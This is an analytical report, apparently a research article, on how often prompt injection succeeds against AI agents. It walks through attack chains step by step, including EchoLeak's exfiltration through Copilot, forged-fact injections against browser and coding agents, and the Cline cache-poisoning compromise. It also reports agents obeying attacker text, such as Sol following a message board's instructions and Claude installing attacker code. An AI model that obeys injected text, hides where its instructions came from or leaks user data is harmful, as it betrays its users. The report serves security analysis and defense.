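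Anthropic also ran several harder tests on Fable 5.1. Two of them used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1 with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario. The extra safeguards were probes that look for injections in tool outputs and, in the browser test, a second check on the agent's actions.

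| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

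The stronger version of Shade, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate sixfold on the same 40 scenarios against the same model. With the probes switched on, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40.

Most of the successful attacks in coding happened because Anthropic runs a filter that looks for requests about hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter is meant to keep criminals from misusing Fable 5.1, but many of the test attacks set it off, and the older model often obeyed them. In the test with the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attackers succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and obeyed none of the injections.

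Anthropic concludes that the fallback explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its more robust models. That may well be right, but the filter removed the attacks that looked most like hacking, not a random sample, and those may also have been the most likely to work on Fable 5.1. In any case, customers buy the whole product, including the fallback, so a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product easier to attack in another way.

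OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, a model that the company trained to find attacks. Its indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist injection, so Astra was tested against the kind of attacker it had been trained to resist. Gray Swan's external result is therefore more informative, though a success rate over 15 attempts will be higher than the rate for one.

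Another experiment in the same card shows that a model that resists injections in one test may not resist them in a new situation. OpenAI gave its agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke this behaviour and classes it as a test of alignment, but it also shows an agent obeying text written by a stranger.

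### Whether one model is safer than another

A model's resistance to injection varies with the task, so a buyer can't read it off one table. In Anthropic's own figures, Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Fable 5.1, a more expensive model, in the browser test without safeguards, where only 0.28% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. Sonnet 5 also did better against both versions of Shade in coding. But when the models operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1.

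*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four AgentDojo settings and attacked them through two channels, to see whether a ranking obtained under one set of conditions holds under another. As its title suggests, it does not. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, which removes most of the randomness and makes comparisons cleaner. But sending the same injection again would then nearly always produce the same result, so this kind of test can't show what an attacker gains by trying again.

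A company should therefore test its agent with the tools and safeguards it will have when deployed. If that isn't practical, the next best evidence is a published result for the same kind of work. For example, the 0.07% injection success rate against Fable 5.1 when it operates a computer would be a poor guide to the risk of letting it work on code from strangers.

### Browser agents since August 2025

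Anthropic has published results for browser agents for longer than for most other uses, and they show a steep fall in how often injections succeed. Its first test, in August 2025, covered an early version of its Chrome extension. Injections succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases when the agent worked by itself without added protection, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025). The protections Anthropic had built by then lowered the rate to 11.2%.

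By November 2025, the success rate of injections was about 1% in a test where Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that the company still regarded 1% as a meaningful risk. An agent may read thousands of pages for a single user, and any of them could contain an injection.

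Notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, on the website hugobowne, report that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of browser environments. The model that scored 1% was older, but Anthropic had since changed both the attacks and the way of counting, so that an environment counted as broken if any attempt in it succeeded. In the same test, attackers broke only one of 148 environments with Claude Mythos Preview, and none when its safeguards were on.

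Later models have stayed at about that level with safeguards on. The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. In the September card, attacks without safeguards succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 environments and against Fable 5.1 in 10. With safeguards on, none succeeded against either model. These environments were new, so the rise from one in 148 doesn't show that the models had become weaker.

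The best evidence of progress comes from comparing models within a single test. When the models operated a computer, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview, released about two months later. Both models faced the same attacks, so the fortyfold difference reflects a real improvement. Better attackers can still undo part of it, as the stronger Shade did in coding.

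If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% confidence limit). The 720 failed attempts in the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, or one success in 240 attempts. If each of the 110 protected browser environments counts as one trial, the limit is 2.7% of environments. Both limits apply only to attackers as good as the ones in the test.

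### What an attacker gains by trying again

The formula that turns a 1% success rate into a 63% chance over 100 tries assumes that the attempts are independent, which can overstate the risk from repeated attacks. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer. Without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight tries and practical certainty long before the 200th. The measured rate reached 78.6% only at the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%.

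Repeated attempts helped so little because injections succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and never in others. Suppose one of 100 agents obeys every injection and the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks an agent at random and attacks it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, far below the 63% given by the formula. Smaller differences between targets have a weaker effect in the same direction. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this chance over targets with different values of p is always at least as high as the chance calculated from the average p.

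The gap is smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark. A single injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time, from which the formula predicts a 5.8% success rate within 15 attempts. The measured rate was 4.8%.

Attempts can also lack independence because the attacker learns from his failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Suppose his chance is 1% on the first attempt and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure. After 50 attempts, he has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 40% if he had learned nothing. Shade learns this way, although it does much of its learning on other models before the test begins. A criminal can do the same by buying a subscription to the target product and practising on his own account, where the intended victim won't see the failures.

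If an attacker emails the same injection to 1,000 assistants and the success rate is 1%, it will produce ten victims on average, whether or not the results are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model in the same way, they may all obey or all refuse. In the extreme case, 99 campaigns out of 100 fail completely and the other one compromises every assistant. Anthropic warns that a single email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarises it. An insurer would find these rare, large losses much harder to cover than small, steady ones with the same average.

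### From a test rate to a risk in use

A controlled test measures how susceptible an agent is once an attacker has reached it. Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the model would always encounter the attack. In ordinary use, somebody has to plant the injection and the agent has to come across it, and no benchmark measures how often that happens. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that a 3.77% success rate in OpenAI's tests does not mean that 3.77% of deployments will suffer a breach.

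Anthropic argues that its Shade tests also give the attacker unusual advantages. The attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every try. The point about setup is stronger for a company's private agent than for a coding tool that anyone can install, because an attacker can learn a lot about the tool by using it, though not what is in the victim's files. An operator who keeps no record of failed tool calls is also unlikely to notice 200 attempts.

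Success rates also don't measure what a victim would lose. Every success counts equally, whether the agent deleted a directory or changed a harmless setting. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks in its September tests by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Gray Swan chose scenarios where the harm would be serious, but the money and files in them are imaginary.

The published rates may understate the risk for many companies, because they describe newly released products that, in some tests, had the developers' own safeguards. A business that connects a bare model to its own tools has to build its own safeguards, and it may also have chosen a different model. On Gray Swan's benchmark in September, an attacker with 15 attempts had at least a 24% chance of succeeding against most of the models from companies other than Anthropic.

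## Researchers' attacks on released products and how their severity is scored

Security researchers also attack products that companies sell, usually through their own test accounts. They publish the result as a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works, made without harming real victims. Unlike a benchmark of the model alone, it can show whether an injection gets past all the defenses the maker has built around the model, such as filters, blocked links and approval prompts.

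### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search all the emails and files its user is allowed to open. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack needed another way to get the data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack step by step and show how it got past a series of Microsoft's safeguards.

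The attacker sends the employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence. The email is phrased as a request to its human reader, and the classifier Microsoft used to catch injections lets it through. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot's search step retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in the email. It puts the most sensitive details it has found into a web address in its answer.

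Microsoft filtered outside links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. A link would still have required a click, so the researchers used an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The window could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside page on request, and the researchers sent the data through it. In the email, the researchers also told Copilot not to mention where its instructions came from, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

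Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. She does have to ask Copilot a question for which its search returns the attacker's email. Aim Security reported the flaw privately and published its account in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. The "real-world" in the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper therefore refers to the product, since no victim is known.

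### Forged facts in browser and coding agents

In EchoLeak, the attacker's email contains instructions for the assistant. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that instead falsify a fact the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment, without giving it any instructions. These attacks fall outside a narrow definition of prompt injection because the agent keeps following the user's instructions. The researchers class them as a form of indirect injection because the attacker uses the same access and can do similar harm.

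The attack exploits the way tools pass results to a model. A tool that reads comments on a website returns each one as structured text, with punctuation separating the author's name from the body of the comment. The website supplies the name, but the body can be written by a stranger. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one comment and the start of another, with a trusted person's name on the second. An ordinary program would treat this as one comment, but a language model often treats it as two. The forged punctuation doesn't have to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted dollar signs in place of quotation marks in 39% of attempts.

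The researchers tried this on released browser and coding agents. In the first attack, the user asks a browser agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. The agent's software gives the model a numbered list of everything on the page, so that the model can click a button by giving its number. The attacker's review contains a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the model tries to read more reviews, it buys the product instead. The attack worked against Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which labels the items at random, so the attacker can't predict the right number.

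The other two attacks targeted the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). In one, a developer asks the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer has recommended on GitHub. The attacker has posted a comment there that appears to contain a second comment from the maintainer, and the agent runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer. In the other, the developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change contains a fake record of the agent fetching the code, showing a harmless version. The agent reviews that version, then merges the attacker's malicious code.

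All three coding agents asked for approval before running a command, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, so these attacks worked only if the user agreed. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, and that there were no public reports of criminals using it. Choi told the site that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned."

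The team also measured how often forged facts fool a model. They added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo, the simulated office and bank, and the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent built on GPT-5.2. The benchmark's 935 existing attacks, which use forged orders, succeeded 0.2% of the time against the same agent. Some of this gap probably exists because AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against them. Even so, the result shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a standard injection test and still be easy to deceive with forged facts.

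Most of the defences they tried were built to catch orders, and they did little here. A filter from Meta that looks for injected instructions detected none of the 108. A second filter, which checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, flagged 14 of them but gave the right reason for only one. The defences that did better often cost the user something:

| Defence | Forged facts that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
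|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on each field | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

### Running code in Manus

Manus is an agent that can connect to its user's email and other accounts and runs code on its own servers. The security firm Salt Labs connected it to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with a hidden injection. Manus recognised the text as malicious and told the user. According to TechRadar, the researchers concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instructions before a separate safeguard stopped it. They therefore looked for something the safeguard would not recognise in time.

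They found it in an obscure way of writing JavaScript that uses only a handful of different characters and looks like gibberish. Manus apparently tried to decode the gibberish to display it, and in doing so ran the code on its server. The warning appeared only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's reward programme for security researchers and said it no longer works. TechRadar's account mentions no victims.

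The researchers showed that a stranger's email could run a program inside Manus, which is a serious breach. Their code was a basic statement that did no damage, and TechRadar doesn't describe them stealing anything. A criminal would still have had to write a program that profited from whatever that server could reach. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration, in which an injection made Manus open its internal code editor to the public internet without asking anyone for confirmation. The editor's password was in a file on the same machine.

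### How a severity score is calculated

News reports about such flaws usually give a severity score out of ten, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Microsoft scored EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high.

Each score combines eight judgements about the flaw. The entry reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes both sets:

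| Component | What it describes | Microsoft | National database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success needs conditions he can't control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access he needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component | Changed | Unchanged |
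| Confidentiality | How much he can read | High | High |
| Integrity | How much he can alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How much he can shut down | None | None |

The first four components produce a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit. Both organisations made the same choices, so both arrived at 3.9, the highest possible value. The three at the bottom produce a score for impact, which also depends on scope. Microsoft's impact score was 4.7 and the national database's was 3.6. If the scope is unchanged, the base score is the sum of the two parts. If it has changed, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08. Results are rounded up to one decimal place:

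Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) = 9.3

National database: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

The whole difference comes from the ratings for scope and integrity. Changing only the scope would raise the national database's score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity rating would raise it to 8.2. The entry gives no reasons for either choice. Microsoft may have reasoned that a flaw in Copilot exposed files belonging to other programs, and that the attacker could alter Copilot's answer as well as read data. If the national database's analysts regarded Copilot and the files it searches as one system, they would have rated the scope as unchanged. CVSS was designed for conventional software, where the boundaries between components are easier to identify.

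The attack's complexity is scored "low" although the researchers had to get around several safeguards, because this component doesn't measure how hard an attack is to invent. User interaction is scored "none" although the employee has to ask Copilot a question. The judgement about interaction made a full point of difference for SearchLeak, an attack on the same product that researchers at Varonis published in June 2026 and that starts when the victim clicks on a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 ("medium") because the victim has to click, while the national database decided that no interaction was needed and scored it 7.5 ("high"). Microsoft also rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own severity scale, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers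 Steal Emails, Files* (2026).

### What the scores leave out

None of the eight components measures how often a flaw has been used, how many systems have it or how much money it has cost. EchoLeak would still score 9.3 if criminals had used it to rob a thousand companies. In the expected-damage formula, the base score mostly reflects damage per success and, to a lesser extent, how easily an attacker can succeed, but not the number of attempts.

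CVSS has an optional second part, which adjusts the base score for the current state of the threat. Microsoft filled it in for EchoLeak, marking the attack code as "unproven" and an official fix as available. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers another Copilot flaw with the same ratings and shows that the adjustment lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1. So a flaw still scores above eight even when it has been fixed and Microsoft knew of no exploitation. "Unproven" is an odd description of EchoLeak, since Aim Security had built a working attack.

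Other ratings do cover actual exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the exploitation of EchoLeak as "none" in June 2025. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of all catalogued flaws. That figure is hard to take literally, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier and no customer could still be running the old version. The STAR Labs page lists only 0.5% for the other Copilot flaw, although its CVSS ratings are identical to EchoLeak's.

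CVSS also has no component for the features that make an agent more dangerous than an ordinary program. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to fill this gap by combining a CVSS score with ratings of ten features of the agent, each worth zero, half a point or a full point. The features include how far the agent acts without approval, which outside tools it controls, whether it remembers things between sessions, works with other agents or can modify itself, how unpredictable its behaviour is, and how hard it is for people to see why it did something.

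Under such a system, the same injection would be rated more serious in Manus, which runs programs on its own, than in a version of Copilot that only answers questions. This improves on CVSS because operators can use the ratings to decide which permissions to remove. But the ten features describe the agent, so they refine the estimate of possible damage but are no better than CVSS for estimating how often attacks happen. Rating them also takes more judgement than scoring the CVSS components, on which Microsoft's and the national database's scores already differed.

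### Favourable conditions and approval prompts

Each of these attacks depends on a few conditions. In EchoLeak, Copilot's search has to retrieve the attacker's email from the mailbox. To forge a comment, the attacker has to know how the agent's tools format their results and post on a page that the victim's agent will read. The developer then has to approve the command. A skeptic of the practical risk can fairly say that researchers arrange these conditions in advance, which a criminal can't do.

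Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Choi and colleagues learned the format of several tools by running them or reading their source code. For agents that run on a company's own servers, they used a jailbreak to make the model reveal the format. This worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort varied. Such conditions also protect a large group much less than they protect one person. Suppose an attack needs three things, and each holds independently for half of all targets. The attack will then work on one target in eight. An attacker who targets a particular executive will probably fail, but one who reaches 1,000 people can expect 125 victims.

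A better reason for caution about the figures is that Choi and colleagues tested models from 2025, so a company using a current one may see lower rates. They have published no figures for newer models, so readers can't tell from their paper how large any improvement is.

How well user approval protects against prompt injection depends on what the user sees. When Claude in Chrome was about to press "Buy Now", its dialog box showed only that Claude wanted to click on the site, without identifying the button or the reason. Claude Code's request to install a malicious package was more informative but also more misleading, because it described the package as the maintainer's suggestion. The agent had been deceived, and it passed the false information on to the person who was supposed to catch it. A developer could have found the truth by opening the GitHub page, but he was using the agent to avoid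 that work.

Severity scores tend to be lower when an attack needs the user's approval. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a rogue browser extension start a preset task in Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's email. This isn't prompt injection, since the rogue extension forges a mouse click and can't choose the wording of the task. But the researchers who found the flaw scored it 7.7 if the user has to approve the task and 9.6 if she has switched approval off. If Claude for Chrome users approve dangerous requests as readily as the developers in Anthropic's study did, the lower score understates the risk.

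### Fixes that close one route

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public heard of it, and Salt Labs' attack on Manus no longer works. These cases suggest that the system of private reports and rewards is working, and that some of the dangers shown in frightening demonstrations no longer exist. The demonstrations of forged facts are an exception, since the researchers had heard of no fix when they published.

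Microsoft has fixed the flaws that researchers found in Copilot, but they have kept finding new ones in closely related products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. An email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024. EchoLeak, in 2025, needed no click, and SearchLeak, in 2026, used a link to a genuine Microsoft address. In August 2026 Microsoft patched three more flaws in the consumer version, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot Personal Flaws Could Let One Click Exfiltrate Data* (2026).

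Some fixes are narrower still. In June 2026, Tenet Threat Labs showed that a fake bug report on the error-tracking service Sentry could take over coding agents that read it. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry responded by filtering the specific text in Tenet's demonstration. An attacker who used different wording would presumably get through. Atlas's random labels are a much better fix, because they defeat every version of the attack that depends on guessing a button's number. Makers can also close off ways for data to leave a product, for instance by blocking all outside images. Fixes of this kind permanently remove one thing an attacker can make the model do, although the model remains as easy to trick as before.

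The claim that makers fix these flaws before anyone uses them also depends on nobody else finding them first. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight months to patch the flaws in the consumer version, and a theft in those months might have gone unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The agent sent the stolen emails from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could have found no trace of the theft in its own network logs. No victims are known in that case either, but the lack of reports from employers would be weak evidence that there were none.

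Makers don't always tell their customers about a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but issued no CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Security teams scan their systems for known CVEs, and those scans miss flaws that don't have one, so anyone still running an old version may never learn of the danger. The number of catalogued flaws is also a poor measure of how many exist.

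### The promptware kill chain

Researchers have now published enough demonstrations to look for trends. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collected 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. The team, which includes the security writer Bruce Schneier, argues that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from a model that security teams use for ordinary break-ins:

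1. The injection enters the model's input.
2. A jailbreak gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse.
3. The injection uses the model to find out what data and tools are available.
4. It saves itself somewhere, such as the assistant's memory, so that it survives the end of the session.
5. The assistant starts fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. The injection spreads to other users, agents or programs.
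7. The assistant does the damage, for example by stealing data or running code.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases included more than five. In one of the more elaborate, a 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory to keep checking a GitHub page for further commands. The researcher could then change what ChatGPT did without a new injection. Another, the Morris II worm, made an email assistant copy the injection into the messages it sent, infecting the recipients' assistants too.

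Saving and spreading increase the risk because they let one successful injection cause many losses. Attacks have also become longer, according to the paper. None of the three cases from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. That makes 22 such cases, although the paper's abstract gives the total as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15.

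The paper concludes that the threat is "not merely theoretical", and the attacks did work on real products. But its table of 36 "known incidents" mixes research with crime, and 34 of them are demonstrations or studies by researchers. Another is a test of ChatGPT's search tool by the *Guardian* newspaper. The paper's reference list mentions a cryptocurrency theft in connection with that test, but the table records only that hidden text changed ChatGPT's answers.

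Only the remaining case clearly involved real money. In November 2024, somebody persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. It took 482 attempts, all sent directly to the agent as messages. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a transfer of the same amount as part of a hacking competition, which would mean that the owners had invited people to try. The table therefore contains one real loss, which happened in a game, and no clearly documented case of a criminal using an injection against an unsuspecting victim.

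The trend towards longer attacks is therefore a trend in research. Assistants gained memory and more tools between 2023 and 2026, which gave researchers more to demonstrate, and a conference is more likely to accept a new kind of attack than a repeat of an old one. Criminals have no reason to use five stages if two will get them the money. The paper also cites the theft of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from a trading bot called AIXBT as an example of what promptware can do, though it doesn't count the theft among its 36 cases. According to the headline of one of its sources, a hacker took the money after gaining access to the bot's dashboard, which sounds more like a conventional break-in than an injection hidden in something the bot read.

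## Attacks by real adversaries

Outside Brodt and colleagues' list, six attacks from 2025 and 2026 look like possible cases of injection against unsuspecting victims. Each is good evidence of practical risk only if it passes three tests:

- A real attacker acted. Somebody attacked a live system without the owner's permission, and not just a test account or a copy.
- Injection was a necessary step. A model followed the attacker's text instead of its user's or developer's instructions, and this gave the attacker something he couldn't have got with the access he already had.
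- Somebody was harmed, for example by losing money, data or control of a computer.

The injection test is the hardest to apply, because criminals can attack AI products without fooling a model. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, an annual survey by a large security company, includes two examples. Criminals broke into Langflow, a platform for building agents, through an ordinary programming flaw, and some installed ransomware. Others published a fake copy of a tool that lets agents send email, and the copy forwarded users' messages to the attacker. Both attacks would have worked just as well even if the models had been immune to injection.

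### The compromised Cline release

Cline is an open-source programming assistant. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue (a public bug report or request) on its project page. On 21 December 2025 the developers added a bot, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to read and respond to each new issue. They let it run commands on the machine GitHub provides for such jobs. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

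The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness later that month. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from a bug report to Cline's users:

1. The attacker posts an issue with a title telling the bot to install a helper program before it continues. The program is the attacker's.
2. The bot installs it, and the attacker's code runs. The bot has few permissions of its own, but it shares a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the project's other automated jobs.
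3. The code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so GitHub deletes the older files. The code then puts doctored versions in their place.
4. At about two in the morning, another job uses the cache to build the nightly release. It runs the doctored files, which steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Only the first two steps depend on a language model, which has to obey the instruction in the title and install the program. Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude obeyed every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, wrote three more times over the next five weeks without getting a useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within half an hour.

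By then somebody else had apparently used it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes searching a public archive of GitHub activity and recovering a deleted issue from 28 January. The issue's title contained an injection copied from tests that Khan had run in a public repository. Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool that he had written and released publicly.

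On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all, but it had deleted the wrong one. A week later, someone used the credential that still worked to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a registry from which programmers install software. For about eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that they hadn't asked for.

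The case passes the test for a real attacker, though the attacker may not have been a criminal. Khan has denied testing on Cline's own repository, according to the AI Incident Database. Bargury found that the account behind the January issue had also attacked a repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. He concludes that the account very probably belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The choice of harmless software and the email to Khan fit that theory. Even so, a researcher with permission would not have sent altered software to another company's users.

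The evidence that injection was necessary is strong but circumstantial. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the bot but doesn't say that this attacker did it. Khan calls the bot the most obvious way in. Nobody has published a log of the bot following the instructions in the January issue, and the person who posted the issue may not be the person who published the altered version. But the attacker had no special access to the project and posted an injection that had worked in tests, and the expected traces appeared within days. Any other explanation would require a separate, unknown way into Cline's systems.

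The attack caused real but small harm. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post about the attack. The figure is a count of roughly 4,000 downloads, which Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* attributes to the security company StepSecurity. Downloads can exceed the number of people affected because automated systems also install packages, often repeatedly. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so the altered version took effect on some computers. Cline found that the attacker had not accessed user data.

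The attack could easily have done more harm, because the same credential would have let the attacker publish a program that steals passwords. The nightly job also held the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installs, and Cline didn't revoke those until about a week after the suspicious failures. But the attack depended heavily on Cline's mistakes as well as the model's vulnerability to injection. If Cline had acted on Khan's first report, there would have been no bot to attack on 28 January, and if it had revoked the right credential in February, the attacker could not have published anything on the 17th.

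### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking well-known software projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven target repositories, including some belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

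Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the worst damage. The attacker submitted a proposed code change, and one of Trivy's automated jobs ran the code while holding a powerful credential. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker was using the stolen credential to change the project directly. According to Aqua's disclosure, he hid the repository from the public, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension. He also stole a credential from awesome-go, a popular directory of software, on the sixth attempt in 18 hours. In both thefts, automated jobs ran the attacker's code, and no language model was involved on the victim's side.

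The attacker tried prompt injection at least four times and failed each time. Two attempts targeted the ambient-code project, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's file of standing instructions for Claude with instructions to alter the project's front page and post a fake approval. In the later attempt, he disguised these as review guidelines. Claude refused both times and warned the maintainers not to merge the changes. It could not have altered the page anyway, because the project let it read and comment but not write files.

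The other two attempts targeted a bot that sorts issues for Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives the company's own account. In one injection, the attacker told the bot to put his label on every open issue. In the other, he told it to add him to the list of code reviewers, although the name he gave did not belong to a valid account. Claude recognised both injections and went on sorting issues. Less than two hours earlier, the same attacker had got into another Datadog repository because a badly written script ran a command he had hidden in a filename. He added one harmless change there, on a separate branch, before the company's other restrictions blocked him.

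Accounts of the campaign disagree about how many projects the attacker got into. Cohen (2026) confirmed in *Hackerbot-Claw* that the attacker's code ran in three. Datadog confirmed that the attacker also got into its scanner, which wasn't among those three, so the total is at least four. Sharma gives at least four in one part of his post and at least six in another. Whichever count is right, the campaign fails the injection test, because the attacker did harm by means other than prompt injection.

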